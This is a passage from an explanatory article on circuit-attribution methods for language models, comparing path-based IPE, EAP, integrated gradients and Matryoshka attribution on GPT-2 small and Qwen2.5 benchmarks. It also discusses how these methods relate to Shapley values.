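Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)
Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Here a′ is the corrupted value of a, x_b and x_c are the clean inputs to b and c, and f_b and f_c are the functions those nodes compute. The last change goes into the final residual stream, and the path's score is the resulting change in the model's prediction. Only the nodes on the path need recalculating, which takes much less compute than a full run of the network.

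In the four-node network, replacing either path lowers Y by 3, so each path scores 3. Brunello and colleagues score an edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that contain it, as Wang and colleagues do in Shapley Flow. The edge x→A therefore gets 6 and the other three edges get 3 each, the same scores that EAP gives in this network. Shapley Flow gives x→A 4 and the other edges 2 each.

The difference arises entirely because IPE does not average over the orders in which paths can join. It measures only what a path adds when it joins last, so it has the same weaknesses as removing single edges, including a score of 0 for both inputs to an OR gate.

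To avoid scoring every path, IPE searches backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if its score exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path contributes no more than the shorter one it extends, which is false when effects cancel. Suppose a node M outputs A − B, which is 0 on both inputs. The partial path from M to the output scores 0, so the search stops there and misses the two paths through M, whose effects are equal and opposite.

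With a threshold of 0.0001, IPE found 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-analysed circuit for the name task but only 47.6% of its edges. The comparison left out the negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. A low threshold also lets in many other nodes, so the missing edges are a better guide to how far the two circuits differ. Using corrupted values instead of removing messages improved the match only slightly, but the two versions together found every node in the hand-analysed circuit.

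The choice mattered far more on the benchmark. The next table shows results for the name task, with CPR first and CMD second.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 |
| Patching one edge at a time | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 1.82, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.01 |
| IPE, removing messages | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.42, 0.58 |
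| IPE, using corrupted values | 2.24, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.57 |

On GPT-2 small, scoring whole paths did about as well as patching single edges. On Qwen2.5, which has more layers, IPE's CPR was close to that of a random ranking. Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few edges because many of the paths it found shared the same ones. Lowering the threshold would bring in more edges, but the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially as the threshold falls. They consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

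The two scores in each cell can't always describe the same set of circuits. IPE has a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, but a curve with an area of 2.24 must have a distance of at least 1.24 from a constant 1. Presumably CPR uses circuits built from the edges with the highest signed scores, while CMD ranks edges by absolute value and so keeps the negative ones. The CPR values also can't be compared with those of Saurez and colleagues, who report 0.97 for EAP on the same task and model, rather than the 1.20 in this table.

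### Benchmark scores in 2026

When Arora and colleagues published Matryoshka attribution in 2026, it had the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard. It averaged 5.6 across models and tasks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 45.9% to 343.0%, depending on the model and task. The tasks included the name task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

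The method learns a ranking of edges directly, without dividing an effect among them. Each training step draws a random circuit size k and gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1:

mask = σ(s + cₖ)

where s is the edge's current score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range, and cₖ is a constant that makes the masks add up to k. The mask sets the mix of clean and corrupted values. The training step then adjusts the scores to bring the model's output closer to the correct answer. Because k keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for small and large circuits alike.

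A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. It doesn't mean that they are 5.6 times as faithful in the ordinary sense. A method that aimed to reproduce the model exactly would have a CPR of about 1 and rank much lower.

Arora and colleagues therefore introduce a second measure, compactness, which measures how often a circuit still ranks the correct token above the incorrect one, and gives more weight to small circuits. Matryoshka attribution did better than integrated gradients on compactness for some component types and slightly worse for others. A variant trained more on small circuits beat integrated gradients, but the change lowered CPR somewhat.

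None of the methods in their comparison, or in the leaderboard results that Brunello and colleagues reproduce, is presented as a Shapley method. Those lists include single interventions, gradient methods and learned masks, though the full leaderboard may have other entries. The method closest to a Shapley method is integrated gradients, which corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players that can join gradually. After one step of simple gradient descent, Matryoshka attribution's expected scores equal a centred form of integrated gradients, and further training moves them away from it.

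Arora and colleagues see that freedom as an advantage, and cite a 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues. It shows that a method whose credits are linear and add up to the total can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. Shapley values have both properties, and the identical credits they give to AND and OR gates are a small example of the problem. A learned ranking doesn't have to divide a total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and researchers can train the ranking to fit whichever test they choose.
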